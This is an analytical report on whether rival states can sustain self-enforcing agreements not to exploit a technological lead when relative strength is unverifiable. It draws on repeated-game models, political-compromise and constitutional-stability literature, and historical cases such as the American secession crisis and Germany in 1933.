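# Self-enforcing agreements not to exploit a technological lead when relative strength cannot be verified

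## What such an agreement is, and why it must enforce itself

An agreement not to exploit a technological lead is a promise between rivals that whichever of them gets ahead in some powerful technology will not use the advantage to subjugate or ruin the others. Suppose that two rival states, A and B, are each working on a method of breaking into any computer network, however well defended. If only one of them had it, that state could shut down its rival's power grid, read its military orders and more or less dictate terms. Neither knows which of them will succeed first, so they sign an agreement. Each will continue its research, since neither trusts the other to stop, but promises not to use the method against the other if it succeeds first.

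The state ahead at a given time is the leader and the state behind is the follower, and A and B may change places several times. Exploiting a lead means using a temporary advantage to take from the follower, coerce it or destroy it. Restraint means not exploiting a lead beyond agreed limits. It doesn't require the leader to slow down, share its discovery or forgo ordinary profit, so A may use its method to build security software and get rich selling it. A breaks the promise if it threatens to black out B's cities unless B hands over a disputed strait. An actual agreement would have trouble with cases in between, such as A reading B's mail and doing nothing with it, but the clear cases are enough to start with.

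### No court to appeal to

If A and B were firms in one country, a court would enforce their agreement, but no such authority exists above states. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this absence of an enforcer anarchy and warns that it explains less than people think. War is costly, so even under anarchy two states have every reason to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One possible, more specific explanation for their failure to do so is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails because everyone can see that its maker will later gain by breaking it. The pact between A and B is vulnerable to this problem. A may sincerely want the pact while the race is open, but its interest may look very different once it has the method and B doesn't, and B can foresee this as well as A can.

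A self-enforcing agreement has no outsider to enforce it, so it survives only while each party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Telser (1980) states that a party stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. In a later chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) explains that the parties themselves decide whether a violation has occurred. Nobody rules on whether it was wilful or accidental, and the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation. The chapter opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when doing so is against his interest, and a self-enforcing agreement has to work between two such rulers.

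Many ordinary agreements also depend largely on self-enforcement. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) study employment contracts in which a court can check only what the firm paid and whether it employed the worker. The court cannot enforce terms about the quality of the work, so the parties carry out those terms only if both wish to. The terms still have value because the employee works well, expecting to keep the job, and the employer keeps people who work well.

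### What B may not know about A

B may not know how strong A is. Relative strength here means each side's chance of winning if the agreement collapses into open conflict. To estimate it, B needs to know how far A's research has got, which A has reasons to hide. Fearon treats strength as a standard case of private information, something one party knows about itself and the other does not. Before the Russo-Japanese war of 1904, for instance, many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and the historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggests that Japan's deliberate secrecy may have been the reason. The British, Japan's allies, had a better idea of its capabilities.

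Whether A is keeping the agreement is a separate question from how strong A is, because it depends on what A does. If B's capital loses power, B might know in detail what A's method can do and still be unable to tell whether A attacked or a transformer failed. B might also have no idea what A's laboratories contain but be sure that nobody has tampered with its grid. So uncertainty about strength doesn't by itself imply uncertainty about compliance, and an agreement that only requires B to know whether A is complying might survive even if B can't verify A's strength.

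B may also not know whether A's leaders would like to rule B or would be content with their own prosperity. People usually mean this kind of uncertainty when they talk about distrust between states. Fearon agrees that it matters but treats it separately from the commitment problem. In his models of commitment, the states understand each other's motives perfectly, but their situation gives one of them a reason to break its word. He uses the example of the Gulf War of 1990–91, where less competition among oil sellers would have led to higher prices whatever Saddam Hussein intended. Likewise, B could have a complete and reassuring record of what A's cabinet wants this year and still doubt what A will do once it holds the method and has nothing to fear.

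### Seeing a thing and proving it

Economists who study contracts also distinguish between facts that a party cannot observe and facts that are observable but not verifiable, meaning that both parties can see them but neither can prove them to an outsider. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, uses the example of a research unit that tries to produce an innovation for a user. Both parties observe whether the research produced something useful. But a court can enforce a contract only if it can verify the events and actions the contract mentions. If the judge cannot tell a valuable invention from a worthless one, the court cannot enforce a clause that ties payment to the invention's value.

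Suppose now that B's engineers trace the blackout to A by methods that B can't disclose. B knows what happened but cannot convince neutral states. It would lose its case before a treaty tribunal, but under a self-enforcing agreement it can respond without proving anything, by ceasing to cooperate. Lack of proof is therefore much less damaging here than in contract law, though it will still hurt B if it needs allies to help it respond. If B never notices a breach, however, it will not respond at all.

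Strength is a more awkward case because the rival itself is the one that lacks proof. Without courts, A's strength is unverifiable when A cannot prove it to B, whether or not A knows the truth privately. Fearon gives two reasons why A doesn't simply tell B how strong it is. States that want a good bargain have an incentive to misrepresent their strength, so rivals have little reason to believe them. And a state that explains how it would win may hurt its chances of winning. The second reason is especially strong in the running example, because a convincing demonstration of the method would show B which holes to close.

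Lind and Nyström (2007), in *“Observable” and “verifiable”*, raise a serious objection to treating verifiability as a fact of nature. They argue that it is a matter of degree and that the parties largely choose it. They imagine a professor who concludes that one of two new lecturers put in far more effort. The professor must have had grounds, such as an updated syllabus, better course evaluations, or an exam that the other lecturer copied from another university. A court could look at most of the same evidence, and a professor who expected a dispute could have kept computer logs from the start. If the effort can't be verified, it is because somebody decided beforehand that proof wasn't worth the trouble of collecting.

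A and B could likewise have agreed at the outset to inspectors and logs. This seems right about compliance, and it suggests that when people say nobody can check, often nobody has paid for checking. The point applies less well to strength. The professor's logs cost money and reduce privacy somewhat, whereas a state that opens its method to inspection may lose the advantage that the inspectors came to measure. Rivals are still partly choosing to leave their strength unverifiable, but they have good reason to do so.

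### The basic condition

To express Telser's rule arithmetically, suppose A and B face each other period after period, and restraint is worth r per period to each side, compared with the open rivalry that would otherwise prevail. Each follows a trigger strategy, cooperating until it sees a breach and then stopping. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, cooperation never resumes. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives the next period relative to this one. A government that expects to fall within the year, for example, would have a low δ.

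If A breaches now, it makes a one-time gain G beyond what restraint would have paid it this period. From the next period on it loses r every time. In today's terms that loss is δr + δ²r + δ³r + …, which sums to δr/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds when

G ≤ δr/(1 − δ).

With r = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a breach is tempting only if it gains more than nine periods of restraint are worth. With δ = 0.5, the limit falls to 0.5/0.5 = 1, and a gain worth slightly more than one period of restraint is enough to make the agreement fail. Rearranging the condition shows that resisting a gain of G requires a δ of at least G/(G + r), where a higher δ means more patience.

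Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove a general version in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, part of their game theory course. The theorem needs a stable fallback, meaning one where no player could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Any outcome that every player prefers to that fallback can then last, provided the players are patient enough. The fallback's stability makes the threat believable, because once trust has gone, open rivalry is each side's best reply to the other, and B does itself no extra harm by carrying out the punishment. In their example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a lone defector gets 10 and its victim 0. The gain from a breach is 7 and the loss in each later period is 2, so the grim trigger works when δ is at least 7/9 (about 0.78).

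The theorem shows that restraint can last between patient parties, but not that it will, because permanent rivalry is also stable. Relative strength isn't a term in the condition, but it affects both G and r. The stronger A is, the more it can gain from a breach and the less it probably has to fear from the rivalry afterwards. So if B can't tell how strong A is, B can't tell whether the condition holds for A, even when B is quite sure that it holds for itself.

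### Where a technological lead strains it

The arithmetic assumes that the gain from a breach is bounded. Suppose instead that by breaking its promise A secures s in every period from now on, because B never recovers (a danger known as lock-in). Then A compares receiving s in every period with receiving r in every period, and breaches whenever s is larger. This is true however close the discount factor is to 1, so patience no longer helps. How realistic this is depends on the technology. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the assumption that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and use it to argue that a race to build such AI is self-defeating. The same assumption also makes a promise of restraint much harder to keep, since the victim may never be able to reverse a decisive advantage.

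The victim must also still be able to punish. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition doesn't help them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who trusts wrongly dies and can't retaliate. He also gives a version for states, in which an attack need not eliminate the victim. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.8 if it struck first and 0.2 if B did, and war would cost each side 0.1. A can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from attacking, so it stays peaceful only if peace gives it at least that much. B can expect the same from attacking, so it stays peaceful only if A's share is at most 0.3, and no division satisfies both. If war cost each side 0.35 instead, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 would keep both peaceful.

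Fearon doubts that the extreme case is common. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders with extreme views about the advantage of striking first did not reason this way. He finds this unsurprising, since they had all lived at peace with the same military technology. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages aggravate other causes of war by leaving fewer enforceable bargains. This is less reassuring about a breakthrough than about familiar weapons, because nobody has yet lived at peace with the new technology.

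Lastly, the other side has to detect breaches quickly. Jackson and colleagues list fast enough observation among the key ingredients of their result. If B takes two periods to notice a breach, A collects G twice and the punishment starts a period later, which cuts the limit in the first example from 9 to about 4.3. That figure doesn't allow for breaches B never detects or accidents it mistakes for attacks. A method of silent intrusion is close to the worst case for detection.

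Views differ on whether A's promise can still hold. One view is that the leader restrains itself because it expects to be the follower some day and fears what the next leader would do to it. Another compares the promise to a constitution, which rulers obey even with nobody above them because enough of the ruled would act together against a breach. The main opposing argument is Fearon's, that a state whose power is about to grow cannot commit itself not to exploit its future leverage, so its rival may prefer to attack now. More hopeful work relies on the follower's power to resume racing. *The IAEA Solution*, for example, models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader might also bind itself in advance, so that by the time it is ahead, it either cannot exploit the lead or would lose more than it gained by doing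 so.

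## The view that fear of losing the lead sustains restraint

Suppose A gets the intrusion method first and considers using it to take the disputed strait. B can't stop A this year, but B's researchers are good, and in a few years B may have a method that A can't stop. If A has kept its promise until then, B has a reason to keep the same promise, since A might overtake it again, but B loses that reason if A has taken the strait. A therefore holds back because B may later take the lead, even if A doesn't care about B at all.

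In Telser's rule, A's loss from a breach is the protection it would have had when behind. The promise is therefore worth most to a leader that expects to fall behind soon and nothing to one that expects to lead forever.

Economists and political scientists have developed the argument mainly for political parties. Like a technological leader, a party in office can take from its rival while it stays ahead, and its earlier promises don't bind it. The comparison is imperfect, partly because everyone knows who won an election, whereas A and B may not know which of them is ahead.

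### Parties that take turns in office

The economist Alberto Alesina published the early models in the late 1980s; Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, calls his 1988 paper seminal. In a companion piece, *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-party System as a Repeated Game*, Alesina considers two parties with different goals for inflation and unemployment. If each pursues its own goals in office, the economy swings with the elections. But Alesina finds that, because the parties and the public deal with each other repeatedly, concern for reputation can reduce or eliminate the swings.

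A lecture by Acemoglu (2017), *Political Compromise*, presents a related model. Policy is a point on a line, with the voters' favourite point at 0 and the two parties' ideals on opposite sides of it, say at distances of 3 and 2. A party's loss in each period is the square of the distance between actual policy and its ideal. Voters offer the more extreme party a deal in which they keep it in office while it governs at 0 but elect its rival for good after one departure. Keeping the deal gives the party a loss of 3² = 9 in every period. Breaking it to govern at its own ideal brings no loss now but a loss of (3 + 2)² = 25 in every later period, so the party keeps the deal if its discount factor δ is at least 9/25, or 0.36. A party that fears its rival less is harder to hold to the compromise. If the rival's ideal were only 1 away from the voters', δ would have to be at least 9/16, about 0.56.

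In that model, voters do the punishing, but A and B answer to no electorate. *A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) is closer to their situation. Two parties share a pie of fixed size each period, and the party in power decides how to divide it. Their political strength rises and falls by chance, and the odds for the next period depend on the present state. The party in power leaves something for the other and expects the same treatment later. Compromise spares both parties the risk of getting nothing, although it can't enlarge the pie.

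The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), shows that the ruling party's share depends both on its present strength and on whether it has been even stronger at some point since it last took power. If something similar holds for A and B, a leader whose advantage has narrowed may still enjoy the terms of restraint set when its lead was largest.

A central question in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) is how evenly matched rivals must be to sustain restraint. In the paper's first game, chance picks one of two groups to hold power in each period, and that group either leaves the other's programme running or overturns it. A group gets 1 if only its own programme runs, 0 if only the other's does, and b, a value between 0 and 1, if both run. Once either group overturns the other's programme, each group overturns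 whenever it holds power.

The group more likely to hold power does so with probability w in any period. If it overturns the other group's programme, it gets 1 now and an average of w per period afterwards. If it tolerates the programme, it gets b every period. It therefore tolerates when b exceeds 1 − δ + δw, where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, b must exceed 0.55 if the groups are equally likely to hold power, and 0.82 if the stronger group holds it 80 per cent of the time. In the second case, the weaker group would tolerate the other's programme for any b above 0.28, so the obstacle to cooperation is the stronger group, which has less to fear from the other's turn in power.

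This contradicted an established view that politicians wreck each other's work because their own hold on office is insecure. De Figueiredo finds that cooperation is easiest when the odds are even. He also compares random turnover at even odds with strict alternation, in which each group knows that it will be out of power next period. Strict alternation works slightly better, because punishment is sure to come promptly: at δ = 0.9 the required b falls from 0.55 to about 0.53. So the prospect of turnover sustains the cooperation here, and not uncertainty as such. (What happens when nobody knows how durable a lead is, is a separate question.)

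### Why a lasting lead is harder to restrain

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles down robs people less than one who is passing through, because he wants them to have something to take next year. By the same reasoning, a leader secure in its lead might be more restrained than one that fears losing it, because it could think ahead.

Olson's reasoning would hold if a ruler could be rewarded or punished only while it ruled, but Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011) explain in *Power fluctuations and political economy* that groups live on after losing power, and their successors can treat them well or badly. In the paper's model, several groups work, and the group in power distributes everything they produce. Under the best arrangements, each group works and consumes the same amount in every period, whoever rules, so the value of keeping the arrangement doesn't depend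 on how long rulers last. More durable power makes it more attractive to break the arrangement and seize everything, because a group that is likely to stay in power is likely to escape the consequences.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two groups. They set the discount factor so that when a ruler has a 90 per cent chance of staying in power each period, only one of the best arrangements survives, the one that gives both groups equal weight. When the chance is 60 per cent, a range of unequal arrangements survives as well. The result depends on how long people expect power to last, which can differ from how long it does last. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2009) note that the economy still becomes less distorted during stretches when one group happens to stay in power.

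In his lecture, Acemoglu adds some rough evidence against Olson: long-ruling dictators such as Mobutu, Mugabe and the Duvaliers were, if anything, among the worst plunderers. I don't put much weight on this, since they may have stayed in office by plundering.

### A worked illustration

The following example, invented for this report, shows how the durability of a lead affects the incentive for restraint. In each period, if the leader exploits its lead, it gains g and the follower loses l. If the leader shows restraint, both get 0. The lead lasts into the next period with probability p, and otherwise the two switch places. After any breach, whoever leads in a given period exploits the lead.

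Let L be the value, after a breach, of being the leader, and F the value of being the follower. The leader gets g now. Next period it is still the leader with probability p and has become the follower with probability 1 − p. The follower's position is the mirror image. So

L = g + δ[pL + (1 − p)F]

F = −l + δ[pF + (1 − p)L].

Adding the two lines gives L + F = (g − l)/(1 − δ), the combined value of g − l in every period forever. This holds whoever leads, because one side gains g and the other loses l in each period.

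Subtracting the second line from the first gives L − F = (g + l)/(1 − δ(2p − 1)). The leader is better off than the follower by g + l in the current period. This advantage carries forward only to the extent that today's leader is more likely than today's follower to lead in the next period, a difference in probability of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

L is half the sum of these two results. A breach makes A the leader in a world of exploitation, which is worth L, while restraint is worth 0. A therefore keeps its promise when L is no greater than 0, which after rearranging becomes

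(l − g)(1 − δ(2p − 1)) ≥ (l + g)(1 − δ).

The left side can be positive only if l is greater than g, meaning that exploitation harms the follower more than it benefits the leader. Otherwise, taking turns at exploiting is no worse on average than restraint, and the party whose turn comes first would rather start exploiting. Cooperation in De Figueiredo's first game similarly requires b to be above one half, so that two programmes running together are worth more in total than one.

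If the follower loses twice what the leader gains (l = 2g), the condition reduces to p ≤ 2 − 1/δ. At δ = 0.9, restraint holds if p is at most about 0.89, meaning a lead lasts at most nine periods on average. At δ = 0.8, the limit is 0.75, or four periods. A less patient leader will restrain itself only if it expects to lose the lead sooner. The limit also falls if the follower loses less. With a loss of 1.5g, the limit at δ = 0.9 would be about 0.78 instead of 0.89.

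These numbers are quite easy to meet. Fear of losing the lead can sustain restraint even if the lead doesn't change hands every year, provided that being exploited is bad enough and governments look far enough ahead.

### When exploiting a lead makes it permanent

The main objection is lock-in, meaning that A may be able to use its lead to make sure B never gets a turn. In that case p = 1 and the inequality above fails for every δ below 1, so patience helps no more than it did in the basic condition.

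In the condition, p is the durability of a lead whose holder is exploiting it, because restraint is worth 0 in the illustration whoever leads. Using the durability of leads under restraint instead can easily make this objection seem weaker than it is. Even if A and B had swapped places every two years for decades while each left the other alone, A could learn little from that record about how soon B could overtake it after A had wrecked B's laboratories.

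Most of the models above exclude the problem by assumption. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that power changes hands for reasons outside their model, and leave explaining those changes to future work. Grossman fixes each side's chance of winning a conflict, and mentions only as a possible extension that this chance could depend on who won before. Such assumptions are reasonable for a political party that raises tariffs, because the next election takes place anyway.

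De Figueiredo's second game partly models lock-in. The first time a group takes power, it can entrench its programme, for example by writing rigid procedures into law. The programme then survives whatever the other group does, but works less well. If entrenchment destroys little of the programme's value, both groups entrench and overturn what they can of each other's work. If it destroys a moderate amount, only the group less likely to hold power entrenches. If it destroys a lot, neither does, and the game is the same as the first, in which they may cooperate. With even odds of holding power, δ = 0.9 and b = 0.6, his formulas imply that neither group entrenches if doing so would destroy more than about a third of the programme's value.

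De Figueiredo's example is the American tariff. Between 1871 and 1931 the Republicans, who favoured protection, controlled both houses in eighteen of thirty Congresses, and the Democrats in five. Tariffs mostly went up under Republicans and down under Democrats. In 1934 the Democrats, back in power, passed an act that moved control over tariffs from Congress to the president, because presidents tended to be friendlier to trade. The Republicans had not protected their own tariffs in this way, and de Figueiredo argues that they had no need to because they expected to return to power soon. The case fits the model fairly well, although his table includes a Republican act of 1909 that lowered tariffs. He also suggests that evenly matched parties would have kept tariffs steadier, but this is a guess, since the parties were not evenly matched in this period.

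The worrying implication for A and B is that a state has the most to gain from making its position permanent when it got ahead by luck and doubts that it will ever lead again. De Figueiredo's game probably understates this danger, because an entrenched programme protects only what a group won while in power, and its rival still takes office when its turn comes. Technological lock-in would prevent the rival from ever taking the lead.

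### Limits on the leader

A natural reply is that A and B could agree on limits before either leads. While they have similar chances of winning the race, each is about as likely to end up behind a permanent lead as to hold one, so if l exceeds g, both should want to rule it out. Acemoglu and colleagues find the same preference in their example, where both groups do better if power changes hands often, judged before anyone knows who will hold it. They also point out that societies rarely choose their institutions at that point, since somebody is usually in power already. The reply therefore assumes that A and B sign before either has good reason to think itself the favourite. It also assumes that the limits still bind once A is ahead, because if nothing enforces them, A faces the same temptation as before.

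A leader may have some reason to accept limits even while it is ahead. In the same numerical example, a ruling group with the better terms does worse when power is more durable, because its rival will eventually take over and, expecting a long stay in power, will want more in return for keeping the deal. But this argument applies only to a leader that expects to lose its lead some day, and a leader capable of lock-in does not.

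Limits on the leader can also weaken restraint. Dixit and colleagues, in *The dynamics of political compromise*, found that supermajority rules meant to restrain the ruling party can produce less compromise. The illustration suggests one way this might happen to A and B, though the mechanism in their model may be different. If both states protect their power grids so that the follower loses 1.5g instead of 2g when exploited, each has less to fear from falling behind, and restraint lasts only if leads are shorter.

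Another reply is to limit lock-in. The agreement could forbid only the steps that would stop B from ever catching up, such as destroying its laboratories or cutting off its supply of computers, and leave lesser abuses to ordinary retaliation. At δ = 0.9 and l = 2g, a one-in-nine chance per period that B overtakes an exploiting A is enough to deter exploitation. Whether leads in AI change hands that often is an empirical question, but B's chance has to stay that high while A does its best to stay ahead. B might also prefer a preventive attack to waiting for its chance.

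Fear of B's next turn can't enforce this ban, because after a successful violation B has no next turn. The reply works only if lock-in is costly, or slow enough that B notices and responds before it is complete. Suppose that A can make its lead permanent at a one-time cost K. It then gets g in every period, worth g/(1 − δ) in total, so only a K of at least that size deters it. This is 10g at δ = 0.9 and 100g at δ = 0.99. Patience helped restraint as long as the lead could change hands, but now makes it harder. Acemoglu likewise argues that looking further ahead is no improvement in dictators who can arrange to stay in power. The benefits of patience can be limited for other reasons too. In *On dynamic compromise* (2009), a model of legislators, compromise exists only when discounting is neither too small nor too large.

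The illustration is also harsher than necessary, because in it B can hurt A only by taking the lead. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the groups out of power can respond to a seizure by stopping work, which leaves the ruler with only what it produces itself. Even a ruler certain to stay in power would therefore lose something by robbing them. B has similar leverage if A wants to live off B's industry, since A then needs B's people to keep working, but not if A only wants the strait.

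## The view that restraint can hold as a constitution holds

An elected government controls the army, the police and the treasury. No higher authority can force it to respect the constitution or hold the next election, yet many governments do both. This makes a constitution the closest well-studied case to the promise between A and B. Rival groups agree on what the winner may do before they know who will win, and the winner then keeps to those limits although it could ignore them. Courts don't change the comparison much, since they have no army to enforce their rulings against the government.

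People who live under a constitution can punish a breach at once, without waiting for their own turn in power. They can refuse to obey or to pay taxes and, as a last resort, they can fight.

Constitutions still often fail. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate a half-life of sixteen years for democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005. If the risk were constant, that would be about a 4 per cent chance of failure each year. The comparison gives A and B some reason to think their promise could hold, but it doesn't show that success is likely.

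### Why resistance has to be joint

According to a summary on the education site PolicyEd, an article on seventeenth-century England by the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast describes two ways a ruler can make a commitment believable. The ruler can build a record of responsible behaviour or accept constraints that leave no room to break the commitment. They say the first method has seldom worked, largely because rulers short of money eventually broke their word. England adopted the second after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament took a central role beside the Crown and judges became independent of it.

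This does not explain why the Crown put up with Parliament. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that limits on rulers last only when respecting them is in the rulers' own interest. He treats policing those limits as a coordination problem among citizens, which is harder to solve because their situations differ.

In an invented example, a government takes 3 from one group and gives 1 of it to a second group. Each group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance works only if both resist. The first group is willing, since it would give up 1 to save 3. The second group would lose 1 by resisting and also give up the 1 it received, so it has no reason to help unless it expects to be robbed later. If it expects to lose 3 next period unless the two groups bring the government down now, it resists when 3δ is greater than 2, which means its discount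 factor δ is above two thirds.

Patience isn't enough, because each group will stay at home if it expects the other to. Both need to know in advance which acts will make them turn out together. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions*, which summarises Weingast's work with Sonia Mittal, calls this the consensus condition. Citizens disagree about what the limits should be, so they need clear rules to give them a common point at which to act. Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) applies the idea to law in general. It argues that ordinary people can enforce rules without a central authority, for example by withdrawing cooperation from offenders, if they share a standard for what deserves punishment.

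For A and B, the other citizens would be other states. If A reads B's mail and does nothing with it, some of B's friends will call it a breach and others will call it ordinary spying, and A can probably get away with it. They would find it harder to disagree about whether A had broken a rule against touching anybody's power grid. Such a rule leaves lesser abuses unpunished, but other states might respond together when somebody breaks it.

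### Supporters who can bring the leader down

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, finds a version of this in regimes without elections. In his model, a leader conquers an island and must later defeat challengers who arrive at random. He needs captains who will fight for him only if they expect to be paid after the victory, but once he has won, he would like to keep the money.

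Myerson compares several ways of organising the captains. An absolute leader deals with each of them separately, so when he cheats one, the others don't find out. With a weak court, the captains talk to each other and all abandon a cheating leader when the next challenger comes. A strong court can depose him immediately.

In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year (if a year is the unit of time), a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each side brings 30 captains, so every battle is even. Each captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, which leaves the leader with 15. He discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and has a 10 per cent yearly risk of losing his place, so his position is worth 15/0.15 = 100. If he stops paying the captains, he keeps the whole 90 but is sure to lose to the next challenger, so his yearly risk rises to 20 per cent and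 his position is worth 90/0.25 = 360.

Under a weak court, a leader would therefore cheat, and the captains, foreseeing this, never join him. Under a strong court, he gains nothing by cheating, so he pays the captains. A leader who wants to win power therefore does better to set up a court that can remove him. The example also suggests how much the timing of punishment matters, since the weak court's punishment is certain but comes about five years too late.

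It is less clear whether this helps B. Myerson says that the essential contract is between a leader and his active supporters, and the rest of the population isn't a party to it. A's allies, suppliers and engineers may well be able to bring down A's government, but they would normally use that power to get what A had promised them. They would protect B only if they had their own reasons for wanting A to spare it.

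### Limits that lower the stakes

In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) develop a theory of why some constitutions survive. One requirement in their work, as Law & Liberty describes it, is the limit condition, under which a constitution limits what any government may do. People who fear for their property or safety will often support unconstitutional action to keep a threatening party from governing. Limits on government give the losers less to fear and so less reason to revolt.

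The winner benefits too, because it is less likely to face a revolt. If B expects A to take the disputed strait as soon as the intrusion method works, B has a strong motive to sabotage A's laboratory now. That motive weakens if B believes that A will not take the strait even then.

This is compatible with the argument from taking turns, in which restraint is easier to sustain when exploitation hurts the follower badly. In that argument, exploitation happens only after the agreement has collapsed, whereas the limit condition concerns what a winner may do while the agreement is in force. Ideally, then, losing the race would do the loser little harm as long as everyone complied, but a collapse would hurt everyone badly.

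### The range of acceptable terms

Grossman puts both quantities into one model. Two parties, A and B, face the same dispute in every period. The outcome is a number X between 0 and 1, which here can be A's share of control over the strait. A gains αX and B gains β(1 − X), so α and β measure how important the dispute is to each party.

The constitution provides for a regular contest, such as an election, which A wins with probability PA and B with probability PB. If A wins, it may set X no higher than XA. If B wins, it may set X no lower than XB. Either party can instead abandon the constitution and fight. A would win the conflict with probability QA and B with probability QB, and the winner takes everything. Conflict reduces A's payoff by CA and B's by CB. Grossman writes the discount factor as ρ.

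Suppose first that neither party can break the constitution once it has agreed to it. Let m be A's average share over the two possible results of the contest, so m = PA × XA + PB × XB. A prefers the constitution to conflict if αm is greater than αQA − CA. B prefers it if β(1 − m) is greater than βQB − CB. Dividing by α and β, and using the fact that QA and QB add up to 1, gives

QA − CA/α < m < QA + CB/β.

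If A would win 60 per cent of conflicts, and each side would suffer losses in a conflict equal to a tenth of the value it places on the whole strait, both sides prefer any average share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. Such a range exists whenever conflict causes any loss. The range lies around A's chance of winning, so it may exclude terms that look fair, such as an equal split, which here is just too little for A to prefer it to fighting.

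### When the terms enforce themselves

Now suppose either party can break the constitution, and A has just won a contest. B must decide whether to let A govern. If B refuses, conflict starts immediately and recurs in every later period. A must decide whether to respect its limit. If it doesn't, it takes everything this period, but B concludes that A can't keep a bargain, and conflict begins next period.

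A's present and future shares under the constitution are worth XA + ρm/(1 − ρ) in total, measured in units of X. B accepts A's victory if this total isn't too large:

XA + ρm/(1 − ρ) ≤ (QA + CB/β)/(1 − ρ).

A respects its limit if the total isn't too small:

XA + ρm/(1 − ρ) ≥ 1 + ρ(QA − CA/α)/(1 − ρ).

Both can be true only if the upper bound is at least as high as the lower one. Multiplying both bounds by 1 − ρ and rearranging turns this requirement into

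ρCA/α + CB/β ≥ (1 − ρ)QB.

The same steps for a contest that B has won give

CA/α + ρCB/β ≥ (1 − ρ)QA.

A self-enforcing constitution is possible if both inequalities hold. They are easier to satisfy when the losses from conflict would be large relative to the prize, when neither party is much stronger than the other, and when both care about the future. Grossman restated the result in April 2002 after a colleague pointed out an oversight, but the new version reduces to the same two inequalities.

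If the cost ratios CA/α and CB/β are equal and ρ is 0.9, each ratio has to be at least 0.026 when the parties are evenly matched, and 0.047 when one of them would win 90 per cent of conflicts. So when the parties are patient, conflict has to cost only 3 to 5 per cent of the prize per period. At ρ = 0.5, the minimum ratios rise to about 0.17 and 0.3.

Grossman also finds that limits on the winner make agreement possible in some cases where a winner-takes-all contest would fail. A loser who revolts suffers the losses from conflict immediately, while a winner who overreaches doesn't suffer them until the next period, so a limit does more to keep the loser loyal than to tempt the winner. When the sides are equally strong and ρ = 0.9, a contest without limits needs cost ratios of 0.05, about twice the minimum of 0.026 needed with them. At that minimum, the winner gets about 76 per cent and the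 loser 24, so the limits needn't be generous to the loser. But if one side would win 90 per cent of conflicts, limits lower the required ratio only from 0.05 to 0.047.

The low bar is therefore less encouraging for the weaker party than it looks. With QA at 0.9 and cost ratios of 0.05, A's average share must lie between 0.85 and 0.95. B might accept that if the dispute concerned only the strait, but if it concerned B's independence, the agreement would be close to a surrender, even with A complying fully.

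### Secession in 1861 and Germany in 1933

Grossman applies the model to two constitutions that failed. In the first, that of the United States, A represents Northern interests and B represents Southern interests. X = 0 means unrestricted rights for slave owners, and X = 1 means a ban on slavery in the western territories.

For seventy years, compromises had largely kept slavery out of national politics. By 1860, however, the South had fewer Senate seats than the North, and Lincoln won the presidency without carrying a single Southern state. His party also planned to exclude slavery from the territories, which broke the old understanding about what a winner could do. In the model, PA and XA had both risen so far that the South preferred to leave.

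This explains why the old terms failed, but Grossman also asks why nobody found new ones. John Calhoun had proposed two presidents, one for each section, each with a veto. The Crittenden Compromise of December 1860 would have written protection for slavery into the Constitution, and both sides rejected it. Another possibility was to free the slaves and compensate their owners, as Britain had done in the West Indies. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whom Grossman cites, says that Southern slaveholders had watched Britain break its assurances to the West Indian planters as soon as the planters lost their political power.

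Grossman concludes that by 1861 there were probably no terms left that both sides would have kept, because the dispute had become too important. Northern workers, whose living conditions had fallen sharply, wanted free land in the West. Slaveholders had more to lose because the slave economy was growing fast. The model represents these changes as increases in α and β. Both sides also underestimated how destructive the war would be. It killed six hundred thousand men.

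This is plausible, but Grossman has no measurements of α or β. The same history fits an explanation based on changing strength, because the South was becoming a permanent minority. Grossman himself mentions Weingast's view that the old understanding about slavery depended on the balance in the Senate and broke down as the North became dominant.

The case also shows that a stable agreement needn't be a good one. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast judge that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery, and became so again with the Compromise of 1877, but only for white males. The earlier compromises kept peace between North and South at the expense of enslaved people, who had no part in making them. A pact between A and B could also hold for decades while both of them exploited everyone else.

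In the German case, B is the Nazis, A is everyone opposed to them, and X = 0 is a Nazi dictatorship. Between March 1932 and March 1933, the Nazis tried four times to win power through elections. They became the largest party in July 1932 with 37 per cent of the vote, then lost ground in November. In March 1933, even with Hitler already chancellor and the police arresting his opponents, the Nazis and their allies won only a slim majority. Later that month, with storm troopers lining the aisles of parliament, they forced through a law that gave Hitler dictatorial powers.

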